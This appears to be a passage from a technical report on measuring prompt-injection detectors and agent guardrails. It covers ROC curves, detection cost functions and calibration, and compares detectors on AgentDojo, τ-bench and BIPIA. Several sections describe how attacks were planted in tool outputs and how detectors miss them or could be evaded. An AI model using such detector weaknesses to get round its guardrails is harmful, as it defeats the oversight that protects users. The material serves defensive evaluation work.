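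Two guardrails can have the same area under the ROC curve but perform very differently at low false-alarm rates. Provost and Fawcett describe two ways of ranking 100 cases, half of them positive. One method recognises 20 of the positive cases and ranks them at the top. The other recognises 20 of the negative cases and ranks them at the bottom. Both order the remaining cases at random, and both have an area of 0.70. If these were guardrails, the first would catch about 41% of dangerous items at a 1% false-alarm rate and the second would catch less than 2%.

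One alternative is the partial area, which covers only a chosen range of false-alarm rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average catch rate there. Another is to report the catch rate at one fixed, low false-alarm rate. The results for A and B are:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Full area | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average catch rate, 0–20% false alarms | 76% | 78% |
| Average catch rate, 0–10% false alarms | 70% | 62% |
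| Average catch rate, 0–1% false alarms | 40% | 18% |
| Catch rate at 1% false alarms | 60% | 30% |

Which guardrail does better depends on the range of false-alarm rates compared, so a researcher who picks the range after seeing the curves can still cherry-pick. A comparison at one fixed false-alarm rate is easier to interpret because it describes a setting someone could use, but a researcher can cherry-pick that rate too. Reporting several fixed rates, or the whole curve, leaves less room for cherry-picking.

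### Hand's criticism and the replies

Hand raised a deeper objection to the area under the curve in 2009. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Each guardrail has a threshold that minimizes total loss at that ratio. We rarely know the ratio exactly, so we might average the minimum loss over plausible ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

Hand showed that the area under the curve is equivalent to an average of this kind, but with weights that depend on how the guardrail's own scores are distributed. Ranking A and B by area therefore judges A under one set of beliefs about how harmful each kind of error is, and B under another. That makes little sense, because the harm from a stolen payment doesn't depend on which guardrail missed it. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person. Hand's proposed replacement, the H measure,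 uses the same weights for every classifier.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They considered a user who sets the threshold to the score of a randomly chosen test item. If all combinations of cost and base rate are equally likely, the expected loss is:

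(1 − area) ÷ 2 + ¼

This formula is the same for every classifier, so a larger area always means a lower expected loss. Flach and colleagues also point out that Hand's criticism doesn't affect the ranking interpretation, which doesn't involve costs. To consider only the best thresholds, they recommend the area under a cost curve, which plots the lowest achievable loss against the combined effect of costs and base rate.

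The reply does answer the charge that the area is incoherent, but it isn't much help to someone choosing a guardrail. It assumes a threshold drawn at random from the test items, which nobody would use in deployment and which gives even a perfect ranking an expected loss of ¼. The H measure avoids this assumption but still needs a set of weights, and its default weights may not suit a setting where dangers are rare. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) write that the measure has been widely adopted, and they answer users' questions about it, including how to choose the weights. Provost and Fawcett's simpler objection, that any single number can favour a classifier that is worse under the conditions where it will be used, applies to both measures.

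### Low false-alarm rates in prompt-injection research

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) tested its own prompt-injection detector and five existing ones on about 24,000 items, including ordinary chat messages, harmless application inputs and inputs with planted instructions. The researchers set each detector's threshold to reach a target false-alarm rate, as low as 0.05%.

Meta's Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold of 0.5, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. Reducing false alarms to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which lowered the catch rate to 12.8%. Meta had reported a 71% catch rate at 1% false alarms on its own test data.

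| Detector | Area | Catch rate at 1% false alarms | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 8-billion-parameter version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Jacob and colleagues conclude that the area under the ROC curve is a poor guide at low false-alarm rates, since Prompt Guard has the larger area but InjecGuard catches more at a 1% false-alarm rate. But their table also shows Prompt Guard ahead at 0.1% and behind at 0.05%, so even among low rates, which guardrail is better depends on the exact rate.

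Versions of PromptShield built on different language models with the same training data provide clearer evidence. The FLAN-T5-base version had an area of 0.971 and caught 70.7% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. The version using the larger FLAN-T5-large had a greater area, 0.985, but caught only 55.6%. A DeBERTa version had an area of 0.976 and caught 43.2%. Its catch rate at a 0.05% false-alarm rate was recorded as zero because no usable threshold gave a rate that low.

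PromptShield's large lead over older detectors calls for some caution. Its training and test data came from different datasets and worded the attacks differently, but they shared several attack strategies. The other detectors had not been trained on this benchmark. The PromptShield paper also set the thresholds using the test data, and it acknowledges that it should have used separate validation data.

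PromptShield's test did not include tool calls. In Liu's study of October 2026, the fifteen detectors and two LLM judges screened text that an agent would actually receive from its tools. The judges also saw the user's request. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, both provide the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench, all harmless because no attack was present.

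To get dangerous outputs, Liu planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again. On AgentDojo, Liu used the benchmark's own injection points. τ-bench has none, so Liu added attacks to product names, which an outside seller might write. Liu counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean run's output. An early version of a simpler method, searching for the attack text, labelled many attacks as harmless because AgentDojo reformats long text when it produces an output.

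These are the catch rates at a 1% false-alarm rate for six of the detectors and one of the judges:

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
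| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard ranked first of fifteen detectors on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, which means that about 64% of detector pairs were in the same order on those last two. None of these correlations was statistically significant, but with only fifteen detectors, a moderate correlation could easily fail to reach significance.

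False alarms were more predictable. Ranking the detectors by false-alarm rate at their default thresholds gave correlated orders on AgentDojo and τ-bench (Kendall's τ = 0.67). A team can so learn something about false alarms from another agent benchmark, though false-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide. Liu also counts how many tasks these false alarms would block.

Training data probably explains much of the change in rankings. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, but not the attacks used in the test. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, though as short prompts rather than text inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.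 Horizon-Labs was trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources examined.

An ROC curve can also change with the mix of attack types, even though it doesn't change when dangerous items become rarer. With thresholds set for 1% false alarms on BIPIA, Sheltron caught 87% of injections that tried to alter the answer to the user's question, while a judge using Qwen2.5-7B caught 1%. On one group of code attacks, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge caught 61%. Either could come out ahead on a benchmark, depending on the proportions of these two attack types.

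Liu's results also include a change that would look like an improvement to anyone comparing areas alone. Giving Sheltron the user's request as extra input raised its area on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its catch rate at 1% false alarms from 20.1% to 9.0%. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe using this extra input, so the result may not be a fair test of the idea.

The catch rates are probably higher than a deployed system would achieve. Liu chose each 1% threshold using the same harmless outputs used to measure false alarms, whereas a real team has to set its threshold in advance. The attacks were also fixed templates, and an attacker who studied a particular detector could probably evade it more often. Some estimates are also unstable because the AgentDojo comparison had only 585 harmless outputs, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only about six to be flagged. For the Llama judge,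 a few harmless outputs with high scores made the threshold so uncertain that the 95% interval around its 55.3% catch rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. It is therefore unclear whether the judge ranks above or below Prompt Guard 2.

Each of Liu's detectors came with its own training data, so the study can't separate the effect of the data from that of the model design. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several kinds of detector on the same prompts and tested them on new datasets. The best design still changed with the test set. Fine-tuned language models did best on the original test data and on a broad set of jailbreak prompts. A much simpler model based on word frequencies remained competitive on a harder set whose harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words.

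## How can misses and false alarms be weighed in one cost?

The best threshold for a guardrail depends on how often dangerous actions occur and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. So does the choice between two guardrails whose ROC curves cross, as those of A and B do. An ROC curve includes neither quantity. A detection cost function combines both with the error rates to give an expected cost per action.

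### The detection cost function

The best-known version comes from speaker recognition, where software decides whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations of this software since 1996, most recently described by Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. The rules that NIST (2004) published for one of them give the formula as:

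cost = base rate × cost of a miss × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate

Comparisons depend only on the ratio of the two prices, so we can set the cost of a false alarm to 1 and measure everything in false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. At its 1% setting, A misses 40% of dangerous actions, so its cost is:

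0.001 × 100 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.050

That is equivalent to 50 false alarms per 1,000 actions. The table gives the cost of every setting at this weight and at ten times this weight.

| False-alarm rate | A, if a miss costs 100 | B, if a miss costs 100 | A, if a miss costs 1,000 | B, if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.505 | 0.805 |
| 1% | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.410 | 0.710 |
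| 5% | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 20% | 0.215 | 0.203 | 0.350 | 0.230 |
| No guardrail | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

If a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, A's best cost is 0.050 and B's is 0.080. The 10% setting that B's developers advertised costs 0.110, which is more than the 0.100 of having no guardrail. It catches 90% of dangerous actions, but its false alarms cost more than the harm it prevents. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, B's best cost is 0.20 and A's is 0.30. B becomes the better choice once a miss costs more than about 333 false alarms.

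### The base rate is an assumption about use

The base rate in the formula describes the guardrail's deployment, which can differ from the mix in the test set. Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a guide to software for this kind of evaluation, call it a "synthetic" parameter for this reason. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, separate the base rates of the training data, the test data and deployment, and argue that only the deployment rate should be used in the cost. They cite a widely used DNA data set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although the ratio in real DNA is about 1 to 20.

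Developers can therefore test a guardrail on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, which makes the miss rate easier to measure, and still calculate the cost for a base rate of 1 dangerous action in 1,000.

The base rate and the two prices affect comparisons only through one number, which NIST (2024) calls β:

β = (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

β is the number of percentage points of miss rate that are as costly as one percentage point of false-alarm rate. If a miss costs 100 false alarms and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, β is 9.99. A user with ten times as many dangerous actions, each a tenth as costly to miss, has a β of 9.9 and should make almost the same choice. Those happen to be the parameters in the 2004 rules, with costs of 10 and 1 and a base rate of 0.01.

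Provost and Fawcett show that expected cost is constant along lines of slope β on an ROC plot. From A's 5% setting to B's 10% setting, the catch rate rises 15 points and the false-alarm rate rises 5, a slope of 3. A is therefore better when β is above 3, and B is better when it is below 3. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, β equals 3 when a miss is as bad as 333 false alarms. If one in 100 is dangerous, β equals 3 when a miss is as bad as 33.

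Some familiar metrics imply a value of β. Balanced accuracy, for example, weights the two error rates equally, so its β is 1. A team that uses it to choose a guardrail for a setting where one action in 1,000 is dangerous is in effect assuming that a miss is as bad as 999 false alarms. That may be reasonable for an agent that moves large sums of money, but it is a strong assumption that the team may not realize it has made.

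### Comparing the cost with having no guardrail

A cost of 0.050 is hard to interpret by itself, so NIST divides it by the cost of the better of two trivial systems, one that always accepts and one that always rejects. For a guardrail, these are allowing everything and blocking everything. A normalised cost of 0 is perfect, and a normalised cost above 1 means the guardrail is worse than the better trivial system.

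If one miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, allowing everything has a lower cost (0.100) than blocking everything. The normalised cost is then 0.50 for A, 0.80 for B, and 1.10 for B at its advertised setting. Whenever allowing everything has the lower cost, the normalised cost is the miss rate plus β times the false-alarm rate.

The next table gives the lowest normalised cost among the five settings for a wider range of error weights, still assuming that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

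| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | A's best setting | A's cost | B's best setting | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5% | 0.67 | 0.5% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.50 | 1% or 5% | 0.80 |
| 333 | 5% | 0.40 | 10% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 5% or 10% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 1.70 | 20% | 0.50 |

In the last row, A is worse than blocking everything, because even its loosest setting misses 15% of dangerous actions.

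The choice of β can decide whether a system looks useful. NIST's 2024 speaker evaluation set both costs to 1 and used base rates of 0.01 and 0.005, so β was 99 and 199. At a β of 99, A would barely beat having no guardrail, with a normalised cost of 0.995, and B would not beat it. At 199, neither would beat it. NIST had made a larger change in 2010, when it raised β from about 10 to 999. Brümmer and de Villiers, who took part, recall that entrants were at first unsure how to set up their systems for the new β and that NIST had underestimated how many test recordings it needed. But NIST publishes its parameters before the evaluation, so no entrant can choose the β that suits its system.

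### The threshold fixed in advance and the best one found afterwards

The lowest cost in a table like this comes from trying every setting on test data with known answers, which a real user can't do. Speaker-recognition researchers call it the minimum cost, and they also report an actual cost, at the threshold fixed in advance. Martin and colleagues marked the points for both costs on their DET plots. The difference between the two costs measures how badly the developers set the threshold.

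Suppose a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms and B's developers set its threshold at the 10% setting. B's actual cost is then 0.110, and its minimum cost is 0.080. At its 1% setting, A's actual and minimum costs are both 0.050. Half of A's 0.060 lead in actual cost comes from B's poor threshold, which its developers could correct without changing the detector. The other half would remain even at B's best threshold.

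A paper that picks each guardrail's best threshold on the test set reports minimum costs, even if it doesn't call them that. The ROC curve also shows what the scores would allow with the right threshold, which is why Brümmer and de Villiers describe it as optimistic. They still recommend the minimum cost during early development, when researchers want to know whether a detector has potential.

The 2004 rules still required entrants to submit decisions as well as scores. NIST calculated the official cost from the decisions, so entrants had to commit to a threshold. According to a footnote, setting a threshold is a necessary part of any detection system and a difficult research problem. Entrants could practise on development data, but they did not have the answers for the recordings used to calculate the official cost.

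Few guardrail comparisons work this way. Researchers usually run their own method and its competitors on data whose labels they can see, so they don't have to choose a threshold in advance.

### Calculating the threshold from the costs

Choosing a threshold in advance is easier when the guardrail's scores are calibrated, meaning they match actual frequencies. For example, 2% of the actions that score 0.02 should be dangerous.

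Let *q* be the probability that an action is dangerous. Allowing it has an expected cost of *q* × the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when:

*q* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.1%. The common default of 0.5 is right only if misses and false alarms are equally bad.

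With calibrated scores, the threshold can also vary by action. Suppose a false alarm on a payment costs $5 of someone's time and a missed fraud loses the whole payment. The threshold is then 5/505, or about 1%, for a $500 payment and 5/25, or 20%, for a $20 payment.

A calibrated probability depends on a base rate, so it can be wrong in deployment if that base rate came from the test set. Suppose a guardrail was calibrated on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, and it gives an action a score of 0.9. That score is nine times as common among dangerous actions as among harmless ones. If deployment has 999 harmless actions for every dangerous one, the odds of danger are 9 to 999, a probability of only about 0.9%. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the guardrail should let this action through.

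The factor of nine is a likelihood ratio. It doesn't include a base rate, so each user can combine it with their own. Rearranging the rule above shows that blocking has the lower expected cost when the likelihood ratio is greater than β. Here the ratio is 9, which is below the β of 9.99. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (van Leeuwen and Brümmer, 2013) defines calibration for likelihood ratios similarly. A system's output of 9 is calibrated if that output occurs nine times as often for one class as for the other.

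They also report that in 2012 NIST began requiring likelihood ratios instead of true-or-false decisions. Under the 2024 rules, entrants submit the logarithm of the ratio, and NIST applies a threshold of log β for each of the two values of β. Entrants still commit to decisions, because their scores and the published values of β determine every decision. Using two values makes the test harder to pass by luck. Brümmer and de Villiers explain that adding a constant to all the scores can correct the decisions at one threshold, but good decisions at several thresholds require scores with the right scale.

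Publishing a cost function also lets developers train their systems to minimize it. Ramoji, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), in *LEAP System for SRE19 CTS Challenge*, trained part of their speaker-recognition system on a smoothed version of NIST's cost, with the same β values of 99 and 199. On the 2019 test, the minimum cost was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for a standard scoring method that used the same training data. Such tuning is welcome if the cost reflects how people will use the system.

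Calibration can last for years if conditions are stable. van Leeuwen and Brümmer calibrated a speaker-recognition system on data from the 2008 evaluation and tested it on data from 2010. On a cost measure that averages over all operating points, the mean across 25 combinations of recording lengths was 0.376 with a standard calibration method, against a minimum of 0.370.

The problem is probably worse for guardrails, because attackers change their methods and agents acquire new tools. Some detectors' scores are also far from probabilities even before these changes. Prompt Guard, for example, needed a threshold of 0.99988 to keep false alarms near 1%, so a user who applied the threshold formula to its scores would get many more false alarms than expected.

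### Reporting a whole range of costs

A researcher who can choose β after seeing the results can still cherry-pick. In the example, a β of 10 favours A and a β of 1 favours B. Reporting the cost for every β removes that choice.

Drummond and Holte's cost curve does this. Its horizontal axis combines the base rate and the two prices:

*x* = base rate × cost of a miss ÷ (base rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × cost of a false alarm)

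The horizontal axis, *x*, equals 1 ÷ (1 + β), so it runs from 0, where only false alarms matter, to 1, where only misses matter. The vertical axis is *x* × miss rate + (1 − *x*) × false-alarm rate. Unlike NIST's normalised cost, this value is divided by the cost of getting every decision wrong.

Each setting of a guardrail is a straight line on this plot, starting at its false-alarm rate on the left and ending at its miss rate on the right. The line for A's 1% setting runs from 0.01 to 0.40. A guardrail's cost curve follows whichever of its lines is lowest at each point. Only settings on the ROC convex hull ever have the lowest line.

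The two trivial policies are also lines on the plot: allowing everything rises from 0 to 1, and blocking everything falls from 1 to 0. A guardrail is worth using only where its curve is below both lines. With the five settings here, that range is about 0.01 to 0.84 for A and about 0.02 to 0.96 for B. The curves for A and B cross at 0.25, where β is 3.

Holte and Drummond's *Cost-sensitive Classifier Evaluation using Cost Curves* describes a study by Jiang, Cukic and Menzies of models that predict which parts of a program contain faults. The cost curves showed that in many cases the models barely beat the trivial policies, especially when the risk was very high or very low.

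Medical researchers use a related measure called net benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, describe decision curve analysis, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, as the main way to assess whether a prediction model is clinically useful. For a guardrail, the formula is:

net benefit = (hits − false alarms × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) ÷ all actions

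Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous. At a 1% false alarm rate, guardrail A catches 60 of them and raises 999 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, those false alarms cancel the value of about 10 catches, leaving a net benefit of about 50 catches. At a 10% false alarm rate, guardrail B catches 90 but raises 9,990 false alarms, so its net benefit is about −10, which is worse than the zero from allowing every action. Net catches are easier to explain to a manager than a normalised cost.

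Millard and colleagues prove that net benefit and the Brier curve rank the same model best at any given threshold. The Brier curve is a type of cost curve that uses the threshold a user would calculate from the costs, instead of the best one found afterwards. The gap between it and the ordinary cost curve is therefore the model's loss from poor calibration at each setting of the costs. In their simulated example, recalibration alone would make a model much more useful at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6.

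They also warn against averaging either measure over thresholds without considering the costs of the two errors. Net benefit holds the cost of a miss constant and varies the cost of a false alarm, while the Brier curve holds the sum of the two costs constant. The two averages therefore weight the same errors differently and can favour different models.

Decision curves need some adapting for guardrails. If a miss is as bad as 30 to 10,000 false alarms, the relevant thresholds run from about 3% down to 0.01%, which an ordinary plot would squeeze against its left edge. A logarithmic axis would spread them out. The researcher also has to put the deployment base rate into the calculation, because Millard and colleagues assume that the test data already have that rate.

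### If nobody knows the price of a miss

The cost of a rare catastrophe is hard to estimate. A company can estimate the loss from a fraudulent invoice, but the harm from an agent that leaks credentials or deletes a production database could vary by a factor of thousands. The base rate of attacks is also uncertain, because attackers choose how often to attack and may target a weak guardrail more. A precise cost calculated from guesses about both harm and base rate could be more misleading than the two error rates.

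Holte and Drummond reply that a rough estimate is often enough. They cite a comparison of models that predict where landslides could occur. The costs and probabilities were difficult to determine and varied from place to place. But one model had the lowest cost when *x* was below 0.8 and another when it was above, so a planner only needed to know whether *x* was above or below 0.8 for a given place. In the fault-prediction study, software professionals had little difficulty giving approximate costs.

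The same approach simplifies the choice between A and B, because the base rate and the cost of a miss matter only through their product, which is the expected loss from running without a guardrail. B is better if that loss is more than about a third of the cost of blocking everything, and A is better below that. A company may be able to tell which side of this threshold it is on without knowing the base rate or the cost of a miss separately.

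The harm from a miss also depends on whether the agent acts on the attack. Suppose a successful attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but the agent ignores nine out of ten attacks that reach it. A miss is then as bad as 100 false alarms on average, and the better choice changes from B to A.

In *t-DCF*, Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018) built this kind of dependence into a cost function for voice authentication. In their setting, a detector of fake speech works alongside a system that checks the speaker's identity, and missing a poor fake does little harm if the identity check would reject it anyway. The true attack rate was unknown, and they compared leading detectors from two public competitions under a range of assumed rates. When attacks were rare, the detectors scored about the same. At higher rates, the rankings differed from those of the competitions, which had ranked detectors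 by their error rate at the setting where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate.

A range of estimates will not always settle the choice between A and B. If a company's estimates of how many false alarms are as bad as one miss run from 50 to 5,000, either guardrail could still be the right choice. Reporting the range is still useful because a single figure would have hidden the disagreement. At extreme values, another option may be better than both guardrails. With one dangerous action in 1,000, blocking everything becomes better than using B once a miss is considered worse than about 27,000 false alarms. The sensible response would be to take that kind of action away from the agent or require a person to approve it.

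A more serious limit is that cost curves vary the base rate and the weights on misses and false alarms, but hold the error rates constant. Holte (2006) acknowledged in the note *Elaboration on Two Points* that researchers did not yet know how to cope with changes within a class. For guardrails, a new type of attack is such a change, and no range of weights would reveal a drop like PIGuard's between BIPIA and AgentDojo.

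### NEXUS, where the weights make no difference

Unlike most developers of agent guardrails, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) write down a loss function and test different weights in *NEXUS*. NEXUS checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. It combines nine fixed rules, a scan of the arguments for items such as credentials and suspicious addresses, and a calibrated risk score. It can allow the plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or send it back for revision.

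The loss has three parts:

- a penalty for each unsafe plan that NEXUS allows
- a penalty for each safe plan that it does anything other than allow
- a cost for the intervention itself, which is 0 for allowing, 0.1 for revision, 0.3 for confirmation and 1 for blocking

The third part is a practical way to include verdicts other than allow and block, which the standard detection cost leaves out. Hossain and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights for the first two parts, with the penalty for an unsafe plan ranging from 1 to 20. The same pair of thresholds, 0.75 and 0.70, had the lowest loss every time.

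Hossain and colleagues explain that this happened because the thresholds had no effect on the errors being weighted. The result is therefore not evidence that the thresholds suit every user. On their synthetic test set, the rules and the argument scan determined whether NEXUS flagged a plan. It caught 97 of 103 unsafe plans and flagged one of 25 safe plans throughout the range of thresholds. The first two parts of the loss were constant, so changing their weights could not favour one threshold over another. The risk score mainly affected whether NEXUS blocked a flagged plan or asked for confirmation.

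The thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70 are harder to explain. Hossain and colleagues write that the loss depends on how often NEXUS picks the right one of its four verdicts, which peaks at those thresholds. But the published formula adds 1 for a block and 0.3 for a confirmation whether or not the verdict is right. Compared with using rules alone, the risk score correctly changed 35 of 128 verdicts from confirmation to blocking, which raises the average loss under the formula by about 0.19. Minimising the loss as published should therefore favour a higher blocking threshold, with more confirmations and fewer correct blocks.

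Hossain and colleagues present the constant error rates as an advantage, because an operator can adjust the thresholds without making NEXUS less safe, but this also means that adjusting them can't make it safer. For the basic decision of whether to flag a plan, NEXUS had one operating point on this data, with a catch rate of 94.2% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, so an operator who needed fewer misses would have to change the rules. Hossain and colleagues note that if the test set had more medium-risk plans, the best thresholds would depend on the weights again.

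Their loss also uses the test set's base rate of 80% unsafe plans. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, NEXUS would be better than no guardrail only if a miss were weighted more than about 42 times as heavily as a false alarm, counting every intervention on a safe plan as one false alarm. That figure is rough because the 4% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm among 25 safe plans.

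## How do errors on single steps add up to failed tasks?

The previous section covers a guardrail's drawbacks per action, but a user mostly cares whether the whole task gets done. An agent can make dozens of tool calls in one task, and a guardrail that checks every call can raise a false alarm on any of them.

### How false alarms accumulate

Let *f* be the false-alarm rate per call and *n* the number of calls in a harmless task. If errors are independent, the probability of getting through the task with no false alarm is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm is therefore:

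1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| False-alarm rate per call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

If errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per call affects 39.5% of 50-call tasks (1 − 0.99^50). Anthropic's two-stage guardrail for its coding agent blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, which by the same formula would interrupt about 18% of 50-call tasks. Its fast filter alone, with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, would interrupt about 99%.

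The formula depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose every task has 50 calls and the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of them, an average of 0.5 false alarms per task. If the false alarms all fall in the same few tasks, they could affect as few as 1% of tasks. If no task has more than one, they affect 50%.

### Testing the formula on real detectors

Liu's study of prompt-injection detectors provides data for testing the formula. It reports both the share of harmless tool outputs that each detector flagged and the share of tasks with at least one flagged output. The AgentDojo set has 339 outputs from 97 tasks (about 3.5 per task), and the τ-bench set has 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks (about 2.3 per task). The predictions below use these averages.

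| Detector and benchmark | Outputs flagged | Tasks affected, predicted | Tasks affected, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, AgentDojo | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2, AgentDojo | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1, AgentDojo | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard, τ-bench | 11.0% | 23% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2, τ-bench | 66.9% | 92% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1, τ-bench | 4.8% | 11% | 9.3% |

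The formula captures the general pattern but predicts too many affected tasks in all six cases. One reason is that tasks have different lengths. Suppose half of the AgentDojo tasks had one output and half had six, which keeps the average at 3.5. With PIGuard's false-alarm rate and independent errors, 29.5% of the short tasks and 87.7% of the long ones would have a false alarm, for an average of 58.6%. Extra outputs in a long task add little to its chance of a false alarm because it probably has one already.

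Uneven lengths could therefore explain PIGuard's gap, but they can't explain the differences between detectors, since all of them screened the same tasks. Based on the published rates for AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 1 raised about 108 false alarms in 52 tasks and ProtectAI v2 raised about 102 in 67, so Prompt Guard 1's errors must be more clustered.

Clustering makes sense if detectors react to the format of a tool's output, because a task that calls the same tool several times gets several outputs in that format. Liu found that removing the field names from AgentDojo outputs cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% on the test set with planted attacks and hardly changed its catch rate. Guardrails that check actions may have a similar problem. In *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a guardrail to judge individual steps, 43.6% of false alarms were on harmless uses of sensitive tools, and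 a task that needs such a tool may well use it more than once.

Errors can also be more spread out than chance would predict. An older ProtectAI detector flagged about 12 AgentDojo outputs, each in a different task. To learn how many tasks its guardrail will interrupt, a team should therefore count interrupted tasks directly, using tasks as long as its own. AgentDojo tasks, with two or three outputs each, are very short compared with a coding job that takes hundreds of calls.

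### More chances to catch a danger

Compounding over steps can also help a guardrail catch more attacks. Suppose an attack needs three harmful steps and the guardrail catches 60% of such steps. If its misses are independent, it catches at least one step in 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of attacks. If whatever hides the first step also hides the other two, the guardrail catches only 60% of attacks.

Misses seem likely to be correlated. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time, so checking a planted instruction twice adds nothing. Adding a second detector helps only if it has different weaknesses. On BIPIA injections that asked for an unrelated task, PIGuard caught 93% in Liu's study, but it had trained on BIPIA inputs. The next best detector or judge caught 39%, and the others shown caught at most 20%. We can't tell from these totals whether the detectors missed the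 same attacks, but the low catch rates suggest that stacking several detectors would help less than the formula implies.

The guardrail also has to raise the alarm before the harm occurs. If the second of the three steps sends the stolen data, only the first two checks can prevent the theft, and the best case falls from 93.6% to 84%. A guardrail that flags only the third step still gets credit in a trajectory-level benchmark, even though the data has already been sent.

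Some harms don't appear in any single step that a guardrail checks. In *StepGuard*, 17.5% of misses involved risks that built up over several steps. Sankar and colleagues report that LEANGUARD, which checks tool calls, can't stop an attack whose harm is in the agent's written reply. Such attacks succeeded in 41.0% of customer-service and travel episodes without the guardrail and 30.2% with it. Checking more tool calls would not help if the harm is a false statement to the customer.

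### What happens after a flag

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs, assuming that dropping the output or stopping the run makes the task fail. That is a reasonable upper estimate, but the actual effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds.

The simplest response to suspicious content is to drop it. Removing a whole email because of one odd sentence may leave the agent without the invoice number it needs, so removing only the sentence should interfere less with the task. Using a GPT-4o agent, Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared AgentDojo's built-in injection detector with a "sanitizer", a language model that removes suspected instructions and passes on the rest.

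| Guardrail | Completion without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 0% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer and minimizer | 58.4% | 0% |

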